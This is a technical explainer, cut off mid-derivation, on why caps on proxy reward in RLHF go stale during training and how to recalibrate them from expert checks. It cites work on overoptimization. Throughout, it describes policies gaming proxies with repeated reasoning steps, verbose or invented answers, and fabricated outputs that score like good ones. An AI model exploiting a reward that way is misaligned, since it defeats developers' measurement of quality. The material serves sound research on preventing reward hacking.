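# Why caps on proxy reward go stale during training, and how to recalibrate them

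## What a cap on proxy reward is and what it assumes

A cap on proxy reward limits how far reinforcement learning may push the score it optimizes. A cap is useful when the score only approximates the quality developers want, because past some point a higher score tends to come with worse outputs. Developers find that point with a small number of expensive checks, such as expert grades, on the model's outputs at one stage of training. The model then changes as training continues, so the cap may no longer be right for it.

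### Training on an approximate reward

Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning starts from a language model that can already answer questions. The model writes outputs for a prompt, a reward function gives each output a numerical score, and updates to the model's weights make high-scoring outputs more probable. The *policy* is the model in training, treated as a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt. Each update changes this distribution, and the next batch of outputs is sampled from the new one.

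The *true reward* is the quality that developers actually want: a good story, a sound research plan, an accurate summary. No program can compute it for such open-ended work, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes people's real preferences as expensive, noisy and hard to observe. Training therefore uses a *proxy reward*, a score that is easy to compute and stands in for the true one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the subject of Lambert's 2026 textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the proxy is a *reward model*, a neural network that developers train on pairs of outputs that people have ranked. If it gives outputs $a$ and $b$ the scores $r(a)$ and $r(b)$, it predicts that a person will prefer $a$ with probability $\sigma(r(a)-r(b))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. The prediction depends only on the difference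 between the scores, so adding 10 to every score would change no prediction, and a cap of 5.0 that suits one reward model has no meaning for another.

A proxy can also be an automatic metric or a rubric, which is a list of criteria with points attached. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) uses a small, fixed amount of expert judgement to produce a graded score for a model that rewrites questions. It also gives a reason besides cost to use a proxy. Under a pass-or-fail reward, all eight outputs scored zero in 18.34 percent of groups. The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each output only with the others in its group, so a group of equal scores gives no information about how to improve. A graded score provides that information by distinguishing outputs that nearly passed from the rest.

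Training raises the expected proxy reward $\mathbb{E}[r_P(x,y)]$ over prompts $x$ and the policy's outputs $y$. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) states the premise that if the proxy is good, the expected true reward should rise too.

Only a *true-reward check* can show whether it does. A check is one measurement of true reward on one output of the policy, such as an expert's grade. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, study tasks where people can judge outputs well but can judge only a few of them, because few people are qualified or each judgement takes a long time. When Ye and Benton trained directly on the scores of their expert (a stronger model standing in for a person), they needed on the order of 100,000 graded samples. At ten minutes a grade, that would take one human expert about eight years of full-time work.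 One of their procedures that needs fewer grades trains on a proxy for 50 steps and then grades about 100 outputs, which would take about 17 hours at the same pace.

### Overoptimization and distance

Proxy and true reward usually rise together at first. In a typical run, as *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes, the score under a fixed reward model almost always improves, while people's judgement of the outputs improves only at first and then often declines. *Overoptimization* is training in which proxy reward keeps rising while true reward falls. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2024) gives examples of the resulting outputs, such as answers that are far too wordy or contain invented information that creates an impression of expertise. It calls the proxy-reward value beyond which further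 increases go with lower true reward the *proxy point*.

Researchers also want to know how far training has moved a policy, whatever its score. The usual measure is *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence). For a policy $\pi$ and the initial policy $\pi_0$ it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log \pi(y\mid x)-\log \pi_0(y\mid x)\big],$$

the average, over outputs of the new policy, of how much more probable each output has become on a logarithmic scale. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Take a prompt with only two possible answers. If the initial policy gives each a probability of 0.5 and the trained policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is $0.9\ln 1.8+0.1\ln 0.2\approx 0.37$ nats. For a larger distance, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, calculate that picking the highest-scoring of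 1,000 outputs amounts to about 6 nats.

Many training recipes reduce the reward by a penalty proportional to this divergence, which keeps the policy near its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty acted much like early stopping, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings. The penalty limits how far the policy moves, but it is a poor substitute for a limit on the score, because some changes to a policy add divergence without affecting either reward, and some very small changes alter behaviour a great deal.

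### The gold reward model, a stand-in for people

Locating a proxy point precisely takes many measurements, and fitting a curve through it takes more. Gao and colleagues avoided collecting these measurements from people by treating the score of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. This *gold reward model* labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, always marking the output with the higher gold score as the preferred one. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels and then optimized policies against the proxies. Because the gold model costs almost nothing to run, they could measure the "true" reward throughout optimization. The gold model is normally larger than the proxy so that the proxy cannot capture it fully, just as no reward model captures human preferences fully.

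Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) observe in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* that most later work on overoptimization follows this design. The term "gold" now also covers other stand-ins. Moskovitz and colleagues averaged several metrics of text quality and diversity that training did not use. Ye and Benton had Claude Opus 4.1 grade short stories written by an 8-billion-parameter model. Lambert describes an older variant in which researchers split one set of human preferences in half, trained a reward model on each half and optimized against only one of the models. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on that model no longer carried over to the other.

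The method mainly leaves out the gap between a label and what people want. A human grader may prefer an output that merely looks right, but a gold model is right by definition, and Gao and colleagues name this second source of overoptimization as the main limitation of their setup. They add that proxy and gold, both being reward models, may resemble each other more than a reward model resembles a person, and that their policies were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately. The method also leaves out noise, because their gold labels are deterministic, whereas repeated grades from Opus 4.1 on a single grading task varied with a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points out of 100. Working against a gold model is therefore an easier test of a cap than working with human experts.

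### Three ways to limit the proxy

Suppose a developer trains a model to summarize news articles, using a reward model that scores summaries from 0 to 10. In an earlier run, expert grades rose until the mean proxy score reached 6, then fell. In a new run, four typical summaries now score 3, 5, 7 and 9, which gives a mean of 6.

*Stopping at a proxy value* ends the run here. The policy that wrote these four summaries becomes the final one, although the summary that scored 3 could plainly be better. A developer who does not know the proxy point in advance has to collect fresh ratings throughout training and stop when they decline, an approach that Moskovitz and colleagues call simple but expensive. Either way, stopping gives up further improvement. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tests a deliberately pessimistic stopping rule. The rule prevented the decline in true reward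 in every case, but it gave up an average of between 10 and 44 percent of the reward, depending on the environment. Ye and Benton trained against an unimproved proxy and kept the last checkpoint before expert scores fell, which recovered 8 percent of the gain available from direct expert scoring in story writing and 39 percent in planning alignment research.

An *average cap* is a limit on the policy's mean proxy reward, which training enforces as the constraint $\mathbb{E}[r_P(x,y)]\le 6$. Training continues under the cap, and the policy may still improve on the other terms of the objective. Because the constraint applies only to the mean, individual summaries can score above 6. Scores of 2, 4, 9 and 9 satisfy it, as do four scores of 6. Moskovitz and colleagues introduced this kind of cap for a dialogue model with two proxies, one for overlap with a reference reply and one for matching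 its intent. The two had different proxy points, so no single stopping time suited both. Their algorithm instead adjusts each proxy's weight during training to hold that proxy's mean reward near its own limit.

A *per-output cap* limits the proxy reward any single output can receive. With the cap at 6, training replaces each score $r$ by $\min(r,6)$, and the four summaries receive 3, 5, 6 and 6. Raising the lowest score still increases the reward, but raising the 9 to a 10 does not. If every output in a GRPO group scores above the cap, they all receive the same reward, so the proxy provides no training signal on that prompt. The uncapped scores can still drift upwards, because the cap does not push them back down. For example, summaries scoring 6, 6, 7 and 9 have a mean of 7, but each receives a reward of 6. The 6 came from comparing averages, so it is only a first guess at a per-output cap.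 To set one properly, the developer needs to know how expert grades vary with the scores of individual summaries.

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested per-output ceilings, including $\min(r,5.0)$, on a 2-billion-parameter model. Lower ceilings reduced the proxy reward and raised the win rate, the share of prompts on which a stronger model preferred the policy's response to the starting model's. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) applies a similar limit to a proxy that scores each reasoning step. Policies had collected reward from this proxy by repeating steps. The paper's "Clip" mechanism subtracts a threshold from every step's score and sets any positive result to zero, so an extra step can never add to the total and long repetitions earn less than short ones.

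A cap helps only if something other than the proxy determines its level. Fu and colleagues also clipped rewards to within one standard deviation of their running mean. After one pass through the training data, the resulting model won none of its comparisons with the starting model on a standard benchmark with length-corrected scoring, and its responses were more than three times as long as before. A likely reason is that the running mean rises with the policy's scores, which raises the cap. The developer in the summary example would have the same problem if she reset her cap to the latest mean score without asking the experts again.

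### What all three take for granted

Each of these limits assumes that a proxy value measured as safe for one policy is safe for the next. In the example, the expert grades show that a mean score of 6 went with good summaries from the policy that wrote them. A later policy may earn the same 6 with different, worse summaries that the experts have not graded. Let $g_\pi(s)$ be the average true reward of the outputs from policy $\pi$ to which the proxy gives score $s$. A check estimates $g_\pi$ for the current policy. Keeping the cap through further training assumes that $g_\pi$ does not change as $\pi$ changes, at least near the cap.

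The stopping rule relies on the assumption once, to carry the value 6 from the earlier run to the new one. Even that is risky, because Ye and Benton found that the exact point of overoptimization can differ greatly between training trajectories. The two caps are meant to let training continue, so they rely on the assumption again at every later step, and its failure cannot be detected from the scores alone. A policy can stay exactly at its average cap for hundreds of steps while its summaries get worse.

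The same problem arises in control theory, where *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) calculates safety thresholds from data gathered under one control policy and treats each threshold as valid only for that policy. To reuse a threshold for the next policy, the method adds an offset that bounds how much the policy change can shift the measured quantity. A comparable offset for a cap on proxy reward would have to bound how far true reward can fall at a given proxy score, which proxy scores alone can't show.

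Work on language models shows the same dependence. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) includes this dependence in its definition of reward hacking, in which proxy and true reward correlate on a base policy's behavior but the correlation breaks down under optimization. Dai and colleagues found that their proxy picked the better of two responses 75.91 percent of the time when the response resembled the proxy's training data, but only 58.10 percent of the time when it did not. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. Responses unlike the proxy's training data became more common as training went on. Thresholds used elsewhere in training have the same weakness. *C-GRPO* (2026), which calibrates how many outputs to sample for each prompt, proves its guarantee for a fixed policy but in practice recalculates its thresholds every 50 steps. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026)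 adjusts its thresholds continuously because fixed ones can become miscalibrated as the policy and its rewards change.

The assumption sometimes holds. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports on a reward that its developers calibrated once, on answers from four other models, and then froze while they trained a model of 1.7 billion parameters. They had an answer key for all 25,600 samples in each run. The gap between reward and truth stayed flat, and the average reward never exceeded the policy's actual accuracy. This is good evidence that a frozen calibration can stay valid throughout a run, although it comes from a small model and from questions with definite answers. The developers also needed the answer key to establish this, and a developer who relies on sparse expert grades doesn't have one.

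After setting the first cap from true-reward checks, the developer has to notice when it becomes a *stale cap*, one whose calibrated relation to true reward no longer holds for the current policy. The direct remedy is *recalibration*, which means setting the cap again from checks on the current policy's outputs. These checks take expert time, so she must choose a *recalibration interval*, the number of training steps between two recalibrations. Between checks, she may get some warning from a *reward-model ensemble*, several reward models trained separately for the same task, whose disagreement serves as an estimate of uncertainty. If the outputs that the proxy scores highest are no longer better than the rest at any level of the cap, recalibration will not help, and she has to change the proxy.

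## Setting the first cap from true-reward checks

To set a cap, a developer needs to know how true reward changes as the proxy score rises, including after true reward peaks. At least one training run therefore has to continue past that peak while someone measures the true reward of its outputs. For a cap on average proxy reward, Moskovitz and colleagues first search for the proxy scores at which true reward peaks, then start a new run that uses those scores as targets.

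### Finding the proxy points

Their test case is small. The policy starts from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and learns to write the next line of a conversation from DailyDialog, a set of dialogue transcripts. One proxy, METEOR, measures how much a reply overlaps with the real next line in words, synonyms and phrasing. The other, the intent score, is 1 if a classifier assigns the reply and the real line the same type, such as question or statement, and 0 otherwise.

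In the search phase, the researchers trained policies to maximize one proxy at a time, with five random seeds for each proxy and no KL penalty. Without the penalty, a run can continue past its proxy point. Twenty times in each run, they recorded the mean METEOR score, the mean intent score and the evaluation score that stood in for true reward. For both proxies, the evaluation score rose and then fell.

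The peaks of the two sets of runs give a separate proxy point for each proxy. These two values do not make a good pair, because the proxies are correlated and training that raises one also moves the other. The researchers therefore pooled the measurements and fitted a surface $f(s_1,s_2)$ that predicts the evaluation score from the two proxy scores. The highest point of this surface is the *joint proxy point*. They capped METEOR at 0.23 and intent at 0.48.

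The surface is a degree-10 polynomial in two variables, which can have 66 coefficients. It was fitted to 200 measurements from ten runs, so it could take extreme values where measurements were scarce. The researchers hid those regions before looking for the maximum, a step they describe as purely heuristic. The maximum is also predicted from the fitted surface, and no single run attained it.

This search is quick when a program computes the evaluation score, but expert grading would make it very slow. If each of the 200 measurements were the average of 100 grades at ten minutes a grade, one expert would need about 1.6 years of full-time work. Moskovitz and colleagues also refitted the surface with only five measurements per run, or 50 in total, and its peak stayed in the same region. That would reduce the grading to about five months. However, 50 measurements are fewer than the polynomial's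 possible coefficients, so the fit gives only a rough location for the peak.

With a single proxy, the surface reduces to a curve. Dai and colleagues repeated the search on such a curve for one reward model built on a language model. They trained without a KL penalty and plotted gold scores against proxy scores.

The search already assumes that a given proxy score corresponds to the same true reward for different policies. The measurements come from policies that maximized one proxy with no penalty, but the policy that will use the caps trains on both proxies and stays close to its starting point, so it may reach the same pair of scores with different replies.

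### Holding the policy at the caps

Write $J_i(\pi)$ for the mean score of policy $\pi$ under proxy $i$, and $\theta_i$ for that proxy's cap. The second phase keeps the policy as close as possible to the initial policy $\pi_0$ while requiring each mean score to reach its target:

$$\max_\pi\; -D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_i(\pi)\ge\theta_i\;\;\text{or}\;\;J_i(\pi)=\theta_i .$$

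Moskovitz and colleagues call the version with the inequality μ-PPO and the version with the equality ξ-PPO. Both modify PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

The inequality sets a floor on each score, but it can act as a cap because the objective pulls the policy back towards $\pi_0$, where both scores are lower. Once a score has reached its floor, raising it further usually increases divergence with no benefit.

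To enforce these conditions, the method gives each proxy an adjustable weight $\mu_i$, called a *Lagrange multiplier*, and combines everything in one expression:

$$L(\pi,\mu)=-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)+\sum_i \mu_i\,\big(J_i(\pi)-\theta_i\big).$$

Training updates the policy to increase $L$ and the multipliers to decrease it. With a step size $\eta$, the multiplier update is

$$\mu_i\leftarrow\mu_i+\eta\,\big(\theta_i-J_i(\pi)\big).$$

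Suppose the intent target is 0.48 and $\eta=0.5$. If the policy's mean intent score is 0.44, each update adds 0.02 to the multiplier, and intent counts for more in the next round of training. If the mean is 0.50, each update subtracts 0.01.

Under μ-PPO, the weight on a proxy can shrink to zero but cannot become negative. If the intent score stays too high, the algorithm stops rewarding intent but doesn't push it down, and the score can keep rising because training on METEOR also raises it. ξ-PPO allows negative weights, so training lowers a score that exceeds its target.

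Moskovitz and colleagues also tested a literal average cap, which they call All-PPO. It maximizes a weighted sum of the proxies while requiring each proxy's mean to stay at or below its cap. The objective pushes each score up and the constraint pushes it back down, and they found that the scores and multipliers swung more widely than under the other two methods.

All three can produce some swings. The theory behind this kind of training guarantees only that the average of the successive policies converges, and only under conditions that a neural network does not meet. The final policy may therefore be some distance from its targets. The swings tend to be worse when the target lies in the middle of a proxy's range, where proxy points usually lie. A plot averaged over several runs can hide them. To reduce the swings, the researchers bounded the weights and used little momentum in the multiplier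 updates. With more momentum, a weight stayed high long after its score had reached the target.

### Results on the dialogue model

Each standard run lasted 128,000 steps, in 100 rounds of 1,280, and most results are averages over five seeds. μ-PPO and ξ-PPO scored highest in evaluation, ahead of ordinary PPO with fixed weights on the two proxies, and ξ-PPO finished slightly ahead of μ-PPO. The comparison was fair in one important respect, since the researchers gave ordinary PPO ten runs to find good weights, as many as they used to search for proxy points.

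The scores also moved as expected under the constraints. ξ-PPO stayed close to both targets, while μ-PPO kept rising past the intent target, which may explain why it did slightly worse. All-PPO stayed below both caps but did worse than the other two constrained methods, probably because it was unstable. A developer who wants to hold a policy at an average cap therefore has some reason to use an equality constraint instead of an upper limit.

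Moskovitz and colleagues then changed the caps. With both caps 10 percent lower, ξ-PPO improved faster at first, because it reached the easier targets sooner, but its evaluation score levelled off lower. With both caps 10 percent higher, training pushed the proxies past the point where they were useful, and the result was again worse. The joint proxy points also gave better results than the two points estimated separately. These tests support the search method but give little evidence about smaller errors in the caps, because a 10 percent change moves the intent cap by 0.048, about half the range of intent scores that the fitted surface covers (about 0.42 to 0.52).

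In another test, the researchers ran ordinary PPO and ξ-PPO for three times as long, with three seeds each. ξ-PPO was more stable, although one of its runs became unstable after roughly twice the standard length. In that run, the METEOR score fell below its target and the evaluation score fell with it, so a developer watching only the proxy could have noticed the failure.

The "true reward" in all these results was an average of six text metrics, and no person rated the replies. Three of the metrics measured word overlap with the reference line, and three measured the variety or length of the text. The researchers chose them so that overoptimization would appear with both proxies, and state that they did not intend to model human preferences. In one of their sample conversations, the last speaker is upset after being turned down by New York University. The reply "What do you mean? Did something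 happen to you?" got an evaluation score of 0.62, while a confused reply about the university not being big enough "to be a professor" got 0.66. The experiments show that the method can find and hold the peak of a chosen measure, but not that people would prefer the resulting replies.

### Fitting a curve with two parameters

A flexible surface needs many measurements because it assumes very little about the shape of the data. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the shape was regular enough to describe with two numbers. Let $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}$ be the policy's distance from its starting point, and let $R(d)$ be the gain in gold score over the initial policy. For reinforcement learning they found

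$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

They also studied *best-of-n* sampling, which leaves the model unchanged and keeps the highest-scoring of $n$ outputs. There they found

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d).$$

Roughly, $\alpha$ determines how fast true reward grows and $\beta$ how strongly overoptimization reduces it. The reinforcement learning curve has slope $\alpha-\beta\log d-\beta$, which is zero at the peak, $d^*=\exp(\alpha/\beta-1)$, where the gain is $\beta d^*$. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d^*=\alpha/2\beta$, with a gain of $\alpha^2/4\beta$.

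Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it still predicted the gold scores well when they ran an experiment up to $n=60{,}000$. For reinforcement learning, they tried several formulas and kept the one that extrapolated best from small distances to larger ones. That formula cannot be right very close to the starting point, because its slope there is infinite. They warn against extrapolating the formulas to much more capable models.

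As an example, suppose a reinforcement-learning run has the invented values $\alpha=0.6$ and $\beta=0.2$. Their ratio is 3, so the peak is at $d^*=e^2\approx7.4$, a KL divergence of about 55 nats, and the gain there is about 1.48. The table shows where a developer would place the peak if their estimates of one or both values were off by 10 percent, and how much of the maximum gain the policy would have at that distance.

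| Estimated $\alpha$ | Estimated $\beta$ | Estimated peak $d^*$ | KL divergence (nats) | Share of best gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 7.4 | 55 | 100% |
| 0.66 | 0.20 | 10.0 | 99 | 94% |
| 0.60 | 0.22 | 5.6 | 32 | 97% |
| 0.66 | 0.18 | 14.4 | 207 | 65% |
| 0.54 | 0.22 | 4.3 | 18 | 90% |

The peak moves a long way because $\alpha/\beta$ appears in an exponent. For small errors, the percentage change in $d^*$ is about the percentage error in $\alpha$ or $\beta$ multiplied by $\alpha/\beta$, which is 3 here. Best-of-n has no such multiplier, so a 10 percent error in $\alpha$ moves its peak by 10 percent. This can still matter, because the number of samples grows very quickly with distance. If the estimated peak moves from $d=2.5$ to $d=2.75$, the recommended $n$ rises from about 1,400 to about 5,200.

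When the peak moves moderately, the loss of true reward is proportionally much smaller, because the curve is fairly flat near its top. A policy at $x$ times the peak distance keeps a share $x(1-\log x)$ of the best gain, which is 85 percent at half the distance and 61 percent at twice the distance. At about 2.7 times the distance, the policy is no better than the starting policy. Going too far by a given factor loses more true reward than stopping early by the same factor, which is a reason to set a first cap slightly below the estimated peak.

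A developer can estimate $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from measurements at only two distances, because dividing the reinforcement-learning formula by $d$ gives $R/d=\alpha-\beta\log d$, which is a straight line when plotted against $\log d$. Suppose she measures $R$ at $d=2$ and $d=6$, using 100 expert grades at each distance. If single grades have a standard deviation of 1, each average has a standard error of 0.1. Overestimating $R$ by 0.1 at $d=6$ would move the estimated peak from 7.4 to 8.9, and underestimating it by 0.1 would move the peak to 6.3. Checks on both sides of the peak are safer, because they also show whether true reward has begun to fall.

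The formula gives a distance, but a cap on proxy reward is a score. Gao and colleagues could not find a satisfactory formula for how the proxy score grows with distance, so the developer should log the mean proxy score during the calibration run and read off its value at $d^*$. In their experiments, a run with a KL penalty reached a higher proxy score at the same distance than a run without one, but its gold score was no better. A cap measured without the penalty could therefore stop a penalized run before its gold score peaks. This result too may depend on their settings, but it suggests that the calibration run should use the same penalty as the run that will use the cap.

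The fitted values are also specific to one reward model. Gao and colleagues could use the same $\alpha$ for reinforcement learning across proxies of different sizes, but $\beta$ fell as the proxies grew, which moves the peak in true reward to a higher divergence. Policy size mattered much less. True reward peaked at almost the same divergence for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, the only two sizes compared.

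### Caps on single outputs

A cap on an average may be meaningless for single outputs. The intent score in the dialogue experiment is either 0 or 1, so its cap of 0.48 refers to the share of replies with the right type. Applied to each output, $\min(r,0.48)$ would turn every 1 into 0.48. Replies with the right type would still score higher than the others, so the cap would only cut the proxy's weight by about half.

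For proxies with a continuous range, a few graded outputs are not enough to show how true reward varies with the score, because the clean curves appear only in averages over many questions. When Gao and colleagues asked a model "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer "A sponge" scored 0.23 on their proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. An answer about a tornado scored 0.90 and −0.34, and one about a pothole scored 0.95 and 0.55. The sponge and tornado answers suggest that 0.90 is far too high for a cap, but the pothole answer scored highest on both the proxy and the gold model.

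Fu and colleagues' tests of reward ceilings give the most direct evidence on per-output caps. Their runs made two passes through about 33,000 examples, and lowering the ceiling had much the same effect as raising the weight of the KL penalty from 0.01 to 0.1. DeepSeek-V3 judged the answers for the win rates, comparing each pair in both orders. The researchers varied the ceilings to see their effect and did not calculate them from true-reward checks, so the experiment supports using a ceiling but doesn't show how to choose one.

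Another of their measurements gives a better starting point. They converted each proxy score $r$ into $\sigma(r-r_{\mathrm{ref}})$, the reward model's predicted probability that the response would be preferred to a reference response with score $r_{\mathrm{ref}}$. This probability followed the judge's win rate up to about 0.8, and above that the relation weakened. Since $\sigma(1.39)\approx0.8$, the corresponding per-output cap would be about 1.39 points above the reference score. The comparison covers whole training runs, so 0.8 is only a first guess for single outputs.

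A cap measured from a reference response also adjusts to each prompt's general score level, unlike a fixed ceiling such as 5.0. Reward models are usually trained by comparing responses to the same prompt, so the general level of their scores can differ from one prompt to the next. A ceiling of 5.0 removes the training signal on a prompt where ordinary responses already score 5.5, and it has no effect on a prompt where even the most exaggerated response scores 4.

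Fu and colleagues use the converted probability as the reward and call the method Preference as Reward (PAR). It limits the reward to 1 without a sharp cutoff. Raising a response from the reference score to one point above it adds 0.23 to the reward, while raising it from three points above to four adds only 0.03. After one pass through the data, the PAR policy had a length-corrected win rate of 71 percent against the starting model on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, compared with 0.1 percent for the policy trained on the unmodified proxy. PAR's win rate stayed high through a second pass, while two other methods that had worked well in the first pass declined.

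The judge's verdicts seem reasonable for this kind of task. In a separate comparison, two of the researchers graded 200 pairs of responses. Their grades gave PAR policies win rates of 70 and 71.5 percent, compared with 68.5 percent from GPT-5-nano, the model judge in that experiment. The human graders agreed with each other on 78 percent of the pairs and with the judge on about 75 percent.

A smooth limit did not always prevent overoptimization. When Fu and colleagues trained Llama3.1-8B with GRPO on the unmodified proxy, the win rate fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 while the proxy reward rose. With PAR, the win rate fell less, ending near 0.62. The researchers think much of PAR's benefit comes from stabilizing the critic, a network that predicts rewards in PPO and that GRPO does not have. GRPO may also weaken PAR because it divides the reward differences within each group of outputs by the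 group's standard deviation. If every output in a group is near the top of the curve, the rewards differ very little, but the division makes those differences large again. A developer who uses GRPO may therefore need a hard cap or a version of GRPO without this division.

### Keeping good outputs apart

With a hard cap of 6, summaries that score 7 and 9 both earn 6, so training doesn't favor the better one. In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue that capping removes useful distinctions among good outputs, and they ask which limited reward would work best.

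They treat the problem as a *Stackelberg game*, in which one player moves first and the other responds. The developer chooses a reward for each output, anywhere between 0 and a bound $B$. The model then adopts the policy that maximizes expected reward minus $\lambda$ times the KL divergence from its starting policy, where $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. For each prompt, this policy is

$$\pi_r(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\big(r(y)/\lambda\big).$$

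The developer wants the resulting policy to have the highest possible average quality. Let $u(y)$ be the quality of output $y$. If she raises the reward for $y$ slightly, the average quality changes in proportion to

$$\pi_r(y)\,\big(u(y)-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_r}[u]\big).$$

The change is positive when $y$ is better than the policy's average and negative when it is worse. So she should give the full reward $B$ to every output above the average and 0 to every output below it. Wang and colleagues prove that the best reward has this form, with a separate threshold for each prompt. Each threshold must equal the average quality of the policy that the reward produces.

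Suppose the scores of the four summaries (3, 5, 7 and 9) measure quality correctly, the starting policy writes each summary with probability 0.25, and the full reward $B$ doubles an output's relative weight, so that $\exp(B/\lambda)=2$. If the summaries scoring 7 and 9 receive $B$, their probabilities rise to one third each and the other two fall to one sixth each. The average quality is 6.67, which lies between 5 and 7, so the threshold is consistent. If the full reward instead multiplies the weight by four, the threshold rises to 7.29 and only the summary scoring 9 receives $B$.

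With the smaller bound, the summaries that score 7 and 9 still earn the same reward, as they did under the cap. Wang and colleagues recognize that a hard threshold gives many different outputs equal rewards and can change a reward abruptly when a score changes slightly. In practice they use a smooth version, $B\,\sigma\big(a(u(y)-m)\big)$, where $m$ is the threshold and $a$ controls how sharply the reward rises around it. With $a=1$ and $m=6.67$, the four summaries earn 2, 16, 58 and 91 percent of $B$. The rewards now rank all four summaries by score and still have an upper limit. To estimate $m$ for a new prompt, they score ten responses from the starting model and solve for the consistent value.

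In their experiments, the smooth threshold reward outperformed a plain cap with two methods that adjust an unchanged model's word choices as it writes. When Qwen3-8B answered prompts from Reddit using controlled decoding, the cap lowered the average reward from 3.10 to 2.96, while the smooth threshold raised it to 3.37. With a reward-guided search, the cap raised the average slightly, from 3.26 to 3.29, and the smooth threshold raised it to 3.40.

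These figures are weak evidence against capping a proxy, because the reward model that guided the outputs also scored them. A developer caps a proxy because she distrusts its highest scores, so a lower average on that proxy may mean that the cap is working. GPT-4 rated responses from the smooth threshold reward as equal to or better than those from three other baselines in about two thirds of cases, but plain capping was not among those baselines. Wang and colleagues left a test in reinforcement-learning training to future work.

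The theory has the same limitation, since it treats the reward model's score as the user's real utility. It relies on the bound $B$ instead of a measured proxy point. No output's probability can rise by more than a factor of $\exp(B/\lambda)$, so the ideal policy stays within $B/\lambda$ nats of its starting point. This limits the damage from a bad proxy, but it doesn't show at which scores the proxy becomes unreliable.

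Expert grades can show whether differences in proxy score above the cap are worth keeping. If experts prefer summaries that score 9 to those that score 7, the developer should raise the cap of 6 or replace it with a smooth limit that preserves the order. If they rate the two groups equally, the cap removes nothing of value. If they rate the 9s lower, the hard cap is the better choice, because a smooth limit would still favor the worse summaries.

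## Why the same proxy score can come to mean lower true reward

A cap stays valid only while the average true reward at a given proxy score stays the same. That average can change because outputs with different true rewards can earn the same score, and training changes how often the policy writes each of them.

### One score covers many outputs

Let $P_\pi(s)$ be the share of a policy's outputs that receive proxy score $s$, and let $g_\pi(s)$ again be the average true reward of those outputs. The policy's mean true reward is

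$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R]=\sum_s P_\pi(s)\,g_\pi(s).$$

Wang and colleagues' survey of reward hacking describes a proxy as a compression of many aspects of quality into one number. A valid proof and a fabricated one may therefore receive the same score. If a policy replaces valid proofs with fabricated ones that receive the same score, $g_\pi$ falls at that score while $P_\pi$ stays the same. Logged proxy scores show only $P_\pi(s)$, so they would not reveal the change.

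The average can change even if the policy exploits nothing. Gao and colleagues analyse a simple model in which the proxy equals true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. If the noise averages zero, then

$$g_\pi(s)=\mu+(s-\mu)\,\frac{V}{V+N},$$

where $\mu$ and $V$ are the mean and variance of true reward among the policy's outputs and $N$ is the variance of the noise. With $\mu=5$, $V=4$ and $N=1$, outputs that score 7 have an average true reward of 6.6. If training makes the outputs more alike in quality, so that $V$ falls to 1, the same score of 7 goes with 6.0. A larger share of each high score is now luck.

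In this model, a higher proxy score always goes with higher true reward, so there is no proxy score past which true reward starts to fall. But Gao and colleagues saw gold scores fall as proxy scores rose, and concluded that this kind of noise could not fully explain the fall.

### A cap that holds while true reward falls

The smallest useful example has three possible outputs. Output A is a failed answer, B is a good one, and C looks good but is worse than no answer.

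| Output | Proxy reward | True reward | Early policy | Later policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 40% | 40% |
| B | 1 | 1 | 58% | 30% |
| C | 1 | −0.5 | 2% | 30% |

Both policies have a mean proxy reward of 0.60. The early policy's mean true reward is $0.58\times1-0.02\times0.5=0.57$, and the later policy's is $0.30\times1-0.30\times0.5=0.15$. If the developer set a cap of 0.60 on mean proxy reward based on checks of the early policy, the later policy meets it exactly, even though its mean true reward is about three quarters lower.

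More detailed monitoring of the proxy would not help her, because under both policies 40 percent of outputs score 0 and 60 percent score 1. Only $g_\pi(1)$ has changed, from 0.95 to 0.25, and she would need new grades to detect that.

Dai and colleagues found a real group of this kind, the unfamiliar responses on which their proxy lost accuracy. Each contained a token that, according to a model of the proxy's training data, would never appear at that point. A policy can shift toward such responses while keeping the same average proxy score.

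### How far true reward can fall

The size of the loss depends on how much the policy has changed. The *total-variation distance* between two policies is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one into the other:

$$d_{\mathrm{TV}}(\pi,\pi')=\tfrac12\sum_y|\pi(y)-\pi'(y)|.$$

In the example, 28 percentage points move from B to C, so the distance is 0.28. Moving probability from one output to another can change the mean true reward by at most the difference between the best and worst outputs, which gives the bound

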